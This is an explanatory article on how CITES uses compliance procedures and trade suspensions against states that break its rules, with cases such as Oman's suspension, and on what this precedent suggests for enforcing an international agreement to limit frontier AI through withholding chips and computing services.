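# CITES trade suspensions as a precedent for enforcing AI agreements

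## How CITES controls wildlife trade, and what an AI agreement would have to enforce

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) is a 1973 treaty under which states use permits to control cross-border trade in wild animals and plants. When a member breaks the rules, a committee can recommend that all the others stop trading listed wildlife with it. Members regularly cut trade in response, which is rare among civilian treaties. The drafters of an international agreement on advanced AI would also have to decide what happens to a state that joins and then cheats. One option is for the other members to withhold the chips and computing services that AI depends on, and CITES has decades of experience with a similar sanction.

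### The treaty, its lists and its bodies

Delegations from 80 countries negotiated CITES in Washington, and 21 states signed it in 1973, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The treaty took effect in 1975 and now has 185 Parties, meaning the states that have joined and the European Union. They regulate trade in over 40,900 species, most of them plants. The treaty's staff estimate that legal trade between 2016 and 2020 came to about $1.8 billion for listed animals and $9.8 billion for listed plants, which is small compared with world trade as a whole.

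The *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (CITES) divides the species it covers among three Appendices. Appendix I is for species in danger of extinction that trade affects or may affect, such as pangolins (scaly anteaters). Parties generally allow no commercial trade in these species, and the few shipments they do allow, for research or breeding, need both an import and an export permit. Appendix II holds about 97% of listed species. These may not be in danger now but could be if trade were uncontrolled, so Parties allow commercial trade with an export permit. Examples include American ginseng, American alligators and mahogany (U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service, 2024). Appendix III is for species that one country protects at home and wants other countries to help protect, such as the walrus.

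Changes to Appendices I and II need a two-thirds majority of the Parties voting, and they take effect 90 days later. During those 90 days, a Party that opposes a new listing can enter a reservation, after which the other Parties treat it as a non-member only for trade in that species. According to the Congressional Research Service, Japan had 32 reservations in May 2025, all for marine species. Parties that trade with a non-member can still ask for documents comparable to CITES permits.

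The Conference of the Parties (CoP), a meeting of all Parties held about every three years, sets policy and votes on the lists. Between conferences, a smaller group of Parties called the Standing Committee does much of the work and decides compliance cases. Its members are representatives of six world regions, Switzerland (which keeps the treaty's official documents), and the hosts of the last and next conferences. The Secretariat, a permanent staff in Geneva under the United Nations Environment Programme, gathers information and brings cases to the Committee. These bodies have modest resources. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CITES CoP20)* (2025) puts the Secretariat's 2026 budget at about $6.6 million. It also reports that the Standing Committee met for six days in February 2025 with 87 agenda items, ran out of time, and put off eight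 substantial issues.

Under Article XIII of CITES, the Secretariat writes to a Party when it is satisfied that trade is harming a listed species or that the Party is not carrying out the treaty effectively. The Party replies with the facts and, where appropriate, proposes a remedy, and it may authorise an inquiry in its territory. The next Conference of the Parties reviews the answer and "may make whatever recommendations it deems appropriate." The treaty's articles mention neither the Standing Committee nor trade suspension, but the Parties have since used this provision as the basis for a series of compliance measures that rises from advice to a recommendation to suspend trade.

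Articles VIII and IX of CITES contain most of what a Party owes the others. Each Party must:

- name at least one Management Authority, which grants permits, and at least one Scientific Authority, which advises on whether trade harms a species;
- prohibit trade that violates the treaty, punish illegal trade or possession, and provide for the confiscation or return of the goods;
- keep records of exporters, importers, permits and quantities;
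- send the Secretariat a summary of those records every year, and a report on its laws and enforcement every two years.

The Secretariat in Geneva can easily check whether Parties meet some of these duties. It can establish a breach by finding out whether a Party has a law that punishes illegal trade and whether it has submitted its annual report, without having to catch smugglers.

### One consignment of ginseng

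Suppose a dealer in the United States has sold dried roots of wild American ginseng, an Appendix II species, to a buyer abroad. She applies for an export permit to the US Management Authority, a division of the Fish and Wildlife Service. She states the quantity, the purpose (code T, for commercial) and the source (code W, for taken from the wild). These codes come from *Permits and certificates*, a resolution of the CITES Conference in which the Parties also urge authorities not to grant permits for more than the exporter will actually ship.

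Two checks follow. The Scientific Authority, another division of the same agency, must advise that the export will not be detrimental to the survival of the species. This advice is called a non-detriment finding, and the Management Authority must receive it before any trade can go ahead, according to a World Trade Organization (WTO) guide. The Management Authority must also satisfy itself that nobody dug up the roots in violation of American conservation law. (For a live animal, it would also check the conditions of transport.) If the export passes both checks, the Management Authority issues a numbered permit that covers only this consignment and is valid for six months.

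Officers at the port of export compare the roots with the permit. The importing country must see the export permit before it admits the goods. It need not issue a permit of its own, though its national law may require one. Its Management Authority then cancels the export permit and keeps it, so that nobody can reuse it for another shipment. Both countries record the transaction and send the figures to the Secretariat with their annual reports.

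The ginseng can therefore be stopped at either border, because the American authority may refuse a permit or the importing country may turn away a shipment that lacks a valid one. A suspension uses the same two points. If the Standing Committee recommended one against the United States, the importing country would refuse American ginseng even with a valid permit. If the recommendation covered trade in both directions, other Parties would also stop granting permits for wildlife bound for American buyers. They would not need the consent of the government at fault, and they would not need new inspectors because customs officers already check permits. The treaty allows this, since Article XIV leaves every Party free to adopt stricter domestic measures, up to a complete ban on the trade.

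The system's obvious weak point is the honesty and competence of the office that issues the permit. In their resolution on permits, the Parties note a growing use of false and invalid documents for fraud, and warn that permits issued after the goods have left create loopholes for illegal trade. An importing country can examine the stamp on a permit, but it cannot easily tell whether a biologist in the exporting country ever counted the plants. CITES also requires no permit for goods that stay within one country.

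### AI chips and AI services

In the AI case, the goods to withhold are AI chips and AI services. AI chips are specialised processors that companies use in large numbers in data centres to train advanced AI models (the long computation in which a model learns from data) and to run them. AI services provide paid access over a network to rented AI chips or finished AI models. A supplier state is one whose companies make AI chips, the equipment to make them, or AI services that others depend on. The United States is the clearest example.

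A definition that covered only chips would be too narrow, as recent American experience shows. From the early 2020s the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Companies headquartered in China could then not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly among the importers of such chips, according to a lawyers' commentary in The National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In November 2026 the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued a rule against such rentals. The rule's stated aim, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to bring control of remote access closer into line with existing control of physical shipments.

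Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the duty can arise later, when a foreign data centre that already has the chips starts renting them to such customers. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

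A single state imposes these controls, based on where the customer has its headquarters. The buyer's government cannot get them lifted by keeping a commitment, because it has made none. A CITES-style suspension would first require an agreement with duties whose violation can be detected.

### What states would have to promise

Several groups have proposed limits on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Finke (2026) surveys these proposals in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and works with a simple version, which caps the computing power that anyone may use to train one AI model. He points out that models would still improve under the cap because of better data and algorithms. He assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, that some states with lesser but real capability may stay out, and that the members raise the cap in steps as conditions allow.

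A limit on AI training implies two further duties, even if a proposal does not state them. Companies do most of the training, so a government can keep its promise only if it has a law that binds them and an office with the power to enforce it. It must also report roughly how many AI chips it has, where they are, and which large training runs have taken place, because other governments cannot judge whether it has kept the promise without this information. These duties to pass laws, report, and enforce the limit closely resemble those of a CITES Party.

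The comparison is limited because CITES mainly regulates trade across borders, where foreign officers can inspect shipments. A forbidden training run can take place entirely within one country, without any foreign inspection. An AI agreement would therefore depend far more on members' annual reports than CITES does, and other members would have less evidence to check them against. Reservations would also be harder to tolerate. CITES still functions despite Japan's reservations on marine species, but an AI agreement would be largely ineffective if a leading AI power had a reservation on the training ceiling.

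Finke finds two accounts in the literature of how an AI agreement could handle breaches. In one, it works like most other agreements, and a violation might lead to sanctions or referral to the United Nations Security Council. In the other, members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. Finke assumes that these keys do not exist, and concludes that the great powers would then have only minor material reasons to comply and would be guided mainly by concern for their reputation. A trade suspension falls between the two accounts. It would not require keys, and it would do more than damage the offender's reputation, at least if the offender buys its chips or services from abroad.

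An AI agreement would leave less time for enforcement than CITES does. A Party must give twelve months' notice to leave CITES. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, reasoning that builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time and that members would need to be able to respond if an outsider began to catch up. A state that had been warned could then leave before a slow procedure reached the sanction stage.

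### What states have promised so far

As of October 2026, no known treaty in force limited frontier AI. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump and leading American technology companies had signed a White House accord on industry self-policing, but the accord is voluntary and places no duty on other states.

The main development between governments is a dialogue between the United States and China. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in late September that the two sides would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents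 (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the most specific commitment between the two powers so far, but it covers only the use of AI in war and doesn't limit what either may build. AsiaOne's report, which comes from Reuters, describes no inspections or penalties. The Chinese account of the meeting mentioned greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (2026) found no major breakthrough and noted that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures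 that same week against the new American chip rules. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

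## The steps from a first letter to a suspension, and their legal force

A Party that breaks CITES rules receives letters, deadlines and offers of help long before other countries stop trading with it. The Parties set out these steps in 2007 in the Guide to CITES compliance procedures, attached to Resolution Conf. 14.3. The Guide largely recorded existing practice, according to John Scanlon, who headed the Secretariat from 2010 to 2018 and reviewed the procedure in an early 2024 article. In an AI agreement that copied this procedure, the time it takes would matter as much as the severity of the last step. If members could leave on four months' notice, as Finke recommends, a sanction that took longer would reach only those that chose to stay.

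The Parties amended the Guide in 2019, 2022 and 2025, and the 2025 revision is in force. At the 2025 conference in Samarkand, the United States proposed wording to reflect that the Standing Committee's recommendations are not binding. China, supported by Canada and India, wanted the text to state expressly that the template for compliance action plans is voluntary. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the Conference adopted the revision with amendments. These proposals were more about the procedure's legal weight than the order of its steps. In the 2019 revision, the sequence begins with a letter.

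### The letter, the reply and the referral

The Secretariat finds most problems in documents that Parties submit, such as annual reports, texts of laws and answers to special requests. It also acts on tips. In June 2021, several Parties alerted it to irregularities in Cameroon's exports of *Pericopsis elata*, a valuable African hardwood, and it received information suggesting that someone had falsified and trafficked CITES permits.

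The Secretariat then writes to the Party under Article XIII. A separate resolution on enforcement asks the Party to reply within a month, or at least to acknowledge the letter in that time and give an approximate date for a full reply. The Party has to disclose facts only as far as its own laws permit. This correspondence is generally confidential, but compliance findings and reports generally are not. The Party must then have every opportunity to correct the problem within a reasonable time, with the Secretariat's help if necessary. The Guide gives no figure for a reasonable time.

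If the Party does too little, the Secretariat refers the case to the Standing Committee, normally in writing, naming the obligations at stake and assessing why the Party may be unable to meet them. The Secretariat must tell the Party at once. The Committee rejects cases that it considers trivial or ill-founded. Otherwise, it gives the Party time to comment and decides whether it needs more evidence. It may ask the Party to invite a mission, since nobody can inspect a country without an invitation. A case that reaches the Committee by another route normally goes back to the Secretariat, so that the Party gets a letter and a chance to reply. The Committee may skip that stage only in exceptional circumstances and after consulting the Party.

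In the Cameroonian timber case, the tips arrived in June 2021, and the Committee discussed them in March 2022. It then asked the Secretariat to seek an invitation for a mission and to report the findings at its next meeting, in November 2022, as CITES's *Implementation of Article XIII and Resolution Conf. 14.3 (Rev. CoP18)* (2022) records. On that schedule, the first inspection report would come seventeen months after the first information. Much of the delay comes from the Committee's calendar. Because of the pandemic, the Committee took up no compliance cases at its online meeting in May 2021, so it did not discuss a report that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had submitted that March until a year later.

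Only the Committee's regional members vote, except that Switzerland breaks ties. Each of the six regions has between one and four members, depending on how many Parties it contains. The accused Party has the right to take part in the discussion of its case, but it can vote only if it is a regional member. If it cannot afford to attend, it may ask the Secretariat or the Committee for help finding the money. In 2025 the Conference encouraged developing countries facing an Article XIII case to request funding for up to two delegates.

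There is no court of appeal, but the Conference of the Parties can review the Committee's decisions at its next meeting. Under Article XVIII of the treaty, Parties that disagree about its meaning must negotiate, and they can go to arbitration only if both sides consent.

### Eight measures short of suspension

If the problem remains unresolved, paragraph 29 of the Guide gives the Committee eight measures that leave the Party's trade alone. The Committee may:

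- give advice and help the Party find assistance;
- request special reports;
- send a written caution that asks for a response and offers help;
- recommend particular training or other capacity-building;
- provide help, a technical assessment and a verification mission inside the country, on the Party's invitation;
- notify all Parties, through the Secretariat, that the Party has not responded satisfactorily;
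- warn the Party that it is in non-compliance;
- request a compliance action plan with steps, a timetable and a way to check completion.

The Committee may use several of these measures at once, and the Guide does not rank them. CITES (2016), a Secretariat paper for that year's conference in Johannesburg, proposed ranking them as an "onion" of five layers: the written caution, the formal warning, the public notice, the action plan and the suspension. Requests for special reports would come early, and practical help would accompany every layer. The public notice is probably the first step that traders abroad would hear about, so it may be the first to do the Party any harm beyond embarrassment.

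The Committee has followed these steps loosely. The Secretariat conceded in the same paper that the Committee had not used all the measures systematically and that, outside its work on national laws and the sustainability of Appendix II exports, its compliance measures were often recommendations to suspend trade. Scanlon complained in 2024 that swift moves towards sanctions were increasingly replacing the Parties' stepwise procedure. The two accounts are not independent, since Scanlon headed the Secretariat when it wrote the 2016 paper, but the Secretariat had little reason to exaggerate a fault in a procedure it helps to run.

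### The test for a suspension

As the final step, paragraph 30 of the Guide allows the Committee to recommend that Parties suspend commercial trade, or all trade, in one or more listed species with a Party whose failure to comply is "unresolved and persistent" and which "is showing no intention to achieve compliance". The Committee may also recommend suspending trade with a country outside the treaty that does not issue documents comparable to CITES permits. Every such recommendation must be explicitly based on the treaty and on any applicable resolutions, which a footnote lists.

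On an ordinary reading, a Party must meet both halves of the test before the Committee recommends suspending its trade. But intention is hard to judge, and the Committee has often looked at progress instead. In March 2022 the Secretariat commended Laos for its progress and its commitment to the Committee's recommendations, although many problems remained. The Committee asked Laos for a report by February 2023 and warned that it might recommend suspending all the country's commercial trade in listed species if it found the progress insufficient. At the same meeting, it warned Nigeria that it might consider such a step if the country reported no progress by the next meeting. A government that is trying to comply, but slowly, could pass a test of intention and fail a test of progress. Defenders of the Committee's practice can point to paragraph 30, which lists circumstances in which the Committee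 "may" recommend a suspension but does not state that there are no others.

Under paragraph 32, the Committee must also consider the Party's capacity, with particular attention to poor countries and small island states, and the cause, type, degree and frequency of the failure. The measure must be proportionate to the gravity of the failure, and the Committee must consider whether it would harm conservation, for instance by removing the income that gives people a reason to protect a species. The Guide requires the Committee to set out these considerations clearly in its recommendations. The Secretariat admitted in 2016 that the Committee does not always do so, because the summaries of its meetings record little more than the decisions. Outsiders therefore cannot always tell why the Committee recommended suspending trade with one country and only warned another.

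The date a recommendation to suspend trade takes effect depends on the type of case. In disputes over whether a country's exports of an Appendix II species are sustainable, the recommendation takes effect as soon as the Committee endorses the summary of its meeting. When a country has failed to send annual reports, the recommendation generally takes effect 60 days after the meeting and covers all trade, commercial or not. A country can be under several suspensions at once, each with its own conditions for lifting it.

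Under paragraph 34, the Committee withdraws a recommendation as soon as the Party has resolved the matter or made sufficient progress, so a suspension can end before the Party fully complies. The Committee generally reviews existing suspensions at each meeting, and the Secretariat monitors them in between and tells all Parties when one ends. But in cases about sustainable exports, normally only the Committee can lift a suspension, at one of its regular meetings. A country that corrects its mistake a week after a meeting may have to wait many months for the next one.

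### Sixty days for Comoros and Ecuador

On 4 October 2018, at a meeting in Sochi, the Standing Committee recommended that all Parties suspend commercial trade with Comoros and Ecuador because of shortcomings in their national laws. According to CITES's *Seventieth meeting of the Standing Committee* (2018), each government had 60 days to avoid the suspension by adopting appropriate measures, submitting an appropriate timetable for legislation, or taking steps to carry out a timetable it already had. The Secretariat had to inform both governments straight after the meeting, and would notify all Parties of any suspension that took effect when the 60 days ended in early December.

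Governments could use two of the three ways out without passing a new law within the 60 days. An official can draft a timetable in a few weeks, whereas a parliament can take years to pass wildlife legislation. The lenient terms make sense if the purpose of the threat is to bring a neglected bill to a minister's attention. But a timetable is only a promise, and the Committee has to check later whether the government has kept it. At the same meeting, the Committee formally warned fifteen other countries that had reported no progress on their laws and asked them to report progress by 1 February 2019.

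The grace period also shifts part of the decision from the Committee to the Secretariat, which has to judge whether a timetable is adequate while the Committee is not in session. The Committee explicitly delegated a decision of this kind for nine countries with overdue annual reports. It instructed the Secretariat to determine, from the information it had by 31 October 2018, whether any of them had failed to report for three years in a row without adequate justification. If so, the Secretariat would announce a suspension of all trade in listed species 60 days later, without a further vote.

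This feature is useful for an AI agreement because a body that meets once a year could decide the consequence in advance and leave its staff to establish whether a member had met the deadline. The 60 days would also fit within Finke's four-month notice period, but the earlier correspondence would not if it took as long as it did in the Cameroonian case.

### How a recommendation closes a border

No provision of CITES obliges a Party to carry out a suspension. Article XIII provides only for recommendations, and the treaty does not say what happens to a Party that ignores them. The Guide states that it is not legally binding, and the Conference only took note of it and recommended that the Parties refer to it. Scanlon points out, however, that the Secretariat and the treaty's committees must obey instructions from the Conference. The Secretariat therefore has to send out the notice of a suspension,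 but each government decides what to do about it.

A CITES trade suspension stops shipments only when an importing country acts under its own law. That country may refuse even a shipment with a valid permit, because Article XIV allows stricter domestic measures. Under some suspensions, Parties arguably have a duty to refuse shipments. Article II forbids them to allow trade in listed species except in accordance with the treaty, which requires a non-detriment finding before an export. If the exporting country makes no such findings, its permits do not meet the treaty's conditions. This argument is weaker when the country makes sound findings but has failed to submit its annual reports.

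The European Union applies CITES through Council Regulation 338/97, which requires an import permit from a member state's authorities even for Appendix II species. Under the regulation, the European Commission can restrict imports of a species from a particular country after consulting that country and taking account of advice from the member states' scientific experts. National authorities must then reject new applications. A Standing Committee recommendation therefore has no automatic force in the Union. The grounds for a Commission restriction are mostly biological, such as harm to the species or high mortality in transport, so they suit a suspension over unsustainable exports better than one over a missing report. For a missing report, the authorities would have to rely more on their power over individual permits.

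In the United States, the Endangered Species Act of 1973 prohibits trade contrary to the provisions of the treaty. Fish and Wildlife Service inspectors enforce this at the port and can refuse clearance to a shipment without valid documents. The Act does not mention the Standing Committee. An importer could argue that a shipment with a proper permit from a suspended country complies with the treaty, because the Committee's recommendation to suspend trade is not one of its provisions. Article XIV would not settle the argument. It frees the United States from objections by other Parties, but an inspector still needs authority under American law to hold the shipment. The government could reply that the permit is defective because the exporting country has not met the conditions for issuing it. That reply works best where the suspension concerns the quality of the permits.

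Exporting countries resent the delays that stricter national rules can cause. At the 2025 conference, Cameroon wanted clear and predictable deadlines for importing countries' procedures, and the United States and the European Union opposed its wording. The Parties voted 71 to 17 for a milder text, which recommends that countries with stricter measures carry out their formalities in good time.

Some importing countries ignore a suspension or enforce it poorly. The Secretariat received information that Vietnam may have kept trading in Siamese rosewood, a costly furniture timber, with Laos after the Committee had recommended a suspension. Cambodia separately submitted evidence that Vietnam had repeatedly accepted fake permits for this wood between 2013 and 2015. In March 2022 the Committee asked the Secretariat to seek Vietnam's invitation for an investigative mission. At its 2018 meeting in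 Sochi, the Committee had also noted concerns about illegal trade in conch from Grenada and Haiti and in birdwing butterflies from the Solomon Islands despite existing suspensions, and asked the Secretariat to remind Parties of those suspensions. The only remedy against a country that ignores a suspension is a new compliance case, which starts with a letter.

Scanlon raises the possibility that the practice will become customary international law, which can arise when states behave consistently over time and believe that they are legally obliged to do so. Parties have recommended suspensions since their fifth conference, in 1985, and many regularly carry them out. The second condition is harder to meet, because Parties keep describing the recommendations as non-binding. The American proposal in Samarkand is evidence against such a custom. In another article, Voigt and Scanlon asked whether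 the treaty's enforcement was "robust or a house of cards". Its legal basis does look fragile, and the system holds up mainly because importing governments choose to cooperate.

### Whether breaking a resolution is enough

At its meeting in Geneva in November 2023, the Standing Committee argued repeatedly over what counts as a breach. Canada and China wanted it to judge Parties only against the articles of the treaty, while many other Parties wanted it to consider resolutions and decisions as well. Resolutions are non-binding recommendations that the Conference makes under Article XI and that, according to CITES, are intended to guide the Parties over many years.

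A case about captive-bred animals shows why the difference between the treaty and a resolution matters. The treaty relaxes its rules for Appendix I animals bred in captivity, but the Parties defined commercial breeding and set up a register of breeders only by resolution. Before the Committee's meeting in March 2022, the Secretariat received queries about live birds and reptiles that dealers in the European Union and the United Kingdom had exported with permits marked both "captive-bred" and "commercial". The Union had no registered operations for birds or reptiles except falcon breeders in four countries, and the United Kingdom had only five for birds. The authorities said the animals came from hobby breeders, whom they did not consider commercial. Whether the authorities had broken a rule depended largely on how much legal force the resolutions had.

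The case for the Canadian and Chinese view rests on consent. A state that joins CITES accepts its articles. It can enter a reservation to a new listing but not to a resolution, because resolutions were never supposed to bind it. At the 2019 conference, Zimbabwe opposed a revised resolution on which destinations are acceptable for live animals. Since it could not enter a reservation, it wrote to Switzerland that it would not implement the text, which Scanlon describes as a reservation of sorts. The list of resolutions in the footnote to paragraph 30 has also grown, so a Party may face sanctions today for conduct that the list did not cover when it joined. In 2023, many Parties found the Secretariat's reasoning hard to follow and asked which provisions of the treaty the accused Parties were failing to meet.

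On the other side, the articles alone give the Committee little guidance. Article VIII requires "appropriate measures" against illegal trade, and Parties can hardly judge each other's measures without a shared account of what is appropriate. Resolutions provide one, so many Parties consider them crucial to carrying out the treaty. The Committee has also relied on them before. In January 2016 it recommended suspending commercial trade with several Parties until they reported progress on their National Ivory Action Plans, which set out what each government will do about poaching and ivory smuggling and are not mentioned in any article of the treaty. Several Parties objected to the process, but the Conference later wrote it into its resolutions and into the footnote to paragraph 30. Scanlon treats this as tacit acceptance of the broader view.

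The wording of Article XIII also supports the broader side, more than the debate in Geneva might suggest. One of its two grounds for opening a case is that trade is harming a listed species, which can happen without any breach. A suspension on that ground arguably doesn't require a violation of an article, let alone of a resolution.

Scanlon nonetheless thinks that Canada and China are legally correct. He accepts resolutions as guidance on what the articles mean, and insists only that each case rest explicitly on a treaty obligation. He believes the Committee would still consider questions about the legal origin of breeding animals under this rule. The Committee could also have based most of its ivory suspensions on Article VIII, by arguing that a government with rampant smuggling and no plan to stop it is failing to enforce the treaty. The rule would therefore change how the Secretariat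 drafts its cases more often than it would change their outcome. It would protect a Party mainly when the only complaint is its failure to file a document that no article requires.

The Parties did not resolve the matter in 2025. The United Kingdom, supported by Canada, proposed a decision on how to conduct compliance cases. The Conference then told the Standing Committee to consider, with the chairs of the two scientific committees, how it could handle such cases better, and to report to the next conference. CITES lists that instruction as active. Scanlon would prefer a separate compliance committee, or a subcommittee, with enough time to hear the cases. At the 2023 meeting the Standing Committee had to drop about 20 other items from its agenda.

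### Whether a suspension would survive a trade dispute

Most CITES Parties also belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XI of the WTO's main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), prohibits bans on imports and exports. Article I requires a member to treat like products from all other members alike. A country that refuses parrots from one WTO member while accepting the same species from another would appear to breach both articles.

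The country would then have to rely on Article XX, which lists exceptions. One covers measures necessary to protect animal or plant life. Another covers measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, provided that the country also restricts its own production or consumption. In either case, it must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries in the same situation.

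The closest precedent is a WTO dispute over a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not require trawlers to protect sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban related to the conservation of an exhaustible resource, and noted that CITES listed every species of sea turtle in Appendix I. It still ruled against the United States, because American officials had applied the ban rigidly and had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with others. The United States then made the rules more flexible, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised version.

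A CITES suspension has several advantages over the original shrimp ban. A committee of many countries recommends it, the accused Party can respond and get help, and the suspension ends when the Party makes enough progress. The Party also joined the treaty voluntarily. An opponent could reply that CITES only recommended the suspension, so the importing country cannot claim a conflicting duty under another treaty. That reply has limited force because Article XX does not require the defending country to show that another treaty obliged it to act. A stronger objection would be that a country-wide suspension over missing reports is poorly linked to conservation, because it stops trade in plentiful, well-managed species along with endangered ones. Evidence that the Committee had spared other countries with the same failings would also help the complaint, because of the rule against unjustifiable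 discrimination. A country-wide suspension over missing reports would therefore be considerably more vulnerable than a suspension of trade in one overexploited species, which would probably survive.

Scanlon wrote in early 2024 that no WTO dispute had ever directly challenged a CITES compliance measure, although the threat had come up. He expects Parties to contest suspensions more strongly now that CITES covers commercially valuable sharks and timber. The lack of cases is weak evidence that suspensions are lawful, because a suspended government can usually restore its trade much faster by sending the missing reports or drafting a bill than by litigating for years. The WTO's Appellate Body has also lacked the judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so a country that loses before a WTO panel can often block the ruling by appealing.

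A suspension of trade in AI chips would face the same prohibition on trade bans, and the conservation exception would not help. Supplier states would more likely invoke the security exception in Article XXI, which covers, among other things, action taken in an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel ruling on Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. A late report on chip stocks would hardly qualify as one. The members of an AI agreement could lower the legal risk by accepting in the treaty that they may suspend trade with one another, and by asking the WTO for a waiver. The WTO granted such a waiver in 2003 to participants in the Kimberley Process, a scheme against the trade in diamonds that finance rebel groups. Participants refuse rough diamonds from countries outside the scheme.

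## What triggers a suspension: missing laws, missing reports and weak enforcement

A country can lose its trade in all listed wildlife if it lacks an adequate law, stops sending annual reports, or enforces its rules badly. The first two can be checked from documents, but assessing enforcement requires a judgement about what happens in ports, markets and forests. Another procedure, the Review of Significant Trade, can stop exports of a single species. *Implementing CITES in National Legislation*, a Secretariat presentation by Flensborg, sets out these routes and one for captive breeding.

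### Missing laws

Since 1992 the National Legislation Project, based on Resolution Conf. 8.4, has graded each Party's laws. According to CITES's *National laws for implementation of the Convention* (2010), the Secretariat checks whether those laws give the Party the authority to meet four of the duties in Articles VIII and IX: designating the two authorities, prohibiting illegal trade, penalising it and confiscating the goods.

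The Secretariat analyses each Party's laws in consultation with its government. Laws in Category 1 generally meet all four requirements, those in Category 2 meet one to three, and those in Category 3 meet none. In December 2024, 117 of the 185 Parties were in Category 1, 47 in Category 2 and 20 in Category 3, according to CITES's *National laws for the implementation of the Convention* (2025). The remaining Party, Turkmenistan, had only just joined, and the Secretariat waits eight years before it categorises a new Party. In 2010 the Parties noted that about half of them still lacked appropriate measures.

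The test is specific enough for a government to learn exactly what is missing. Belize, for example, needed only to designate its Scientific Authority officially and notify the Secretariat. But the grade is based on the text of the law, so the Secretariat can award Category 1 to a country whose inspectors rarely open shipments.

A Party that reports no legislative progress for more than three years can expect a formal warning. If it still reports none, the Committee may issue a second warning and then recommend that all Parties suspend commercial trade with it in every listed species. The Committee pays particular attention to a list of priority Parties, which it first drew up in 2017 based on how long they had been members, how much wildlife they traded, whether they had already received legal help, and whether they faced other compliance proceedings.

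During the 60-day grace period, a Party can avoid the suspension by taking "significant and substantive steps" towards an adequate law, and a draft law can be enough. Once the suspension is in effect, the Secretariat's practice is to withdraw the recommendation only when a law that meets the minimum requirements is in force. Liberia, under suspension since 2016, had a satisfactory draft before its parliament in August 2023, but the suspension continued.

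### Oman, from first warning to release

Oman joined CITES in March 2008. The Committee sent it a formal warning in October 2018 and a second in August 2019, and agreed to recommend a suspension later if Oman made no substantive progress. Oman then submitted a draft law. In February 2020 it reported that its national legal authority had approved the draft and that other approvals were pending, so the Committee did not recommend the suspension. In July 2023 Oman sent an update identical to the one from 2020.

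The Committee recommended a trade suspension for Oman in November 2023. During the meeting, Secretariat staff met Omani officials three times to explain how to avoid it, and sent three emails afterwards. Oman submitted a report on 27 December and a second on 31 December, ten days before the deadline. The draft law had shrunk from 40 articles to 21. The Secretariat could not see the new text because it was before the Shura Council, Oman's consultative assembly. Oman promised to deal with some of the Secretariat's comments in later regulations, but gave no date.

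The Secretariat concluded that the law alone would not meet the requirements and that Oman had not taken significant and substantive steps. The suspension took effect on 10 January 2024. CITES formally notified all Parties on 2 February, in *Recommendation to suspend commercial trade* (2024), and asked them to inform their customs and enforcement authorities. Customs officers abroad might therefore not have known of the suspension for more than three weeks.

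Oman received more help over the next year than any other Party. The Secretariat analysed Oman's draft law within six days in April and commented on the draft regulations within a day in July. Oman adopted the law on 15 October 2024. Two weeks later the Secretariat confirmed that the revised regulations contained every change it had suggested, and said it would lift the suspension once they were in force.

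Oman (2025) asked the Committee to lift the suspension at its February meeting. It offered to report every three months and issue the regulations by October 2025. Kuwait, a regional member for Asia, called for a vote, and Brazil supported the call. The Committee rejected the request by seven votes to five, according to CITES's *Summary* (2025) of that day's decisions.

The five had a reasonable case, because the Guide allows withdrawal after sufficient progress, and Oman had passed a law and drafted regulations that satisfied the Secretariat. But Oman had already missed several of its own target dates, having first expected the law by June 2024 and the regulations by July 2025. Lifting the suspension early would also have removed the pressure on Oman while one signature was still outstanding, and every other suspended government could have asked for the same terms.

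The regulations followed in 2025. The next year, Oman's Environment Authority issued *Administrative Decision No. 88/2026* (2026) on the procedures for implementing the country's wildlife trade legislation. On 6 May 2026 the Secretariat withdrew the recommendation with immediate effect and moved Oman to Category 1. CITES's *Withdrawal of a recommendation to suspend trade* (2026) attributes the change to "an additional legal instrument" without naming it. This is probably the Environment Authority's decision, which cites both the law and the regulations, but neither document confirms it.

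Oman's suspension lasted almost 28 months. Oman had described its law as nearly ready in 2020 and adopted it nine months after the suspension began, which suggests that the pressure got a stalled bill passed. The Secretariat also gave Oman an unusual amount of help over the same months, which may explain part of the change.

### Drafts that buy time

The November 2023 meeting also produced recommendations to suspend trade with Comoros, Congo and Sierra Leone, but all three avoided suspension by showing progress. Sierra Leone had reached Category 1 by the end of 2024. Congo revised its draft law three times in a few weeks on the Secretariat's advice and promised to adopt it in early 2025. Comoros sent a draft law and a provisional timetable, then stopped communicating.

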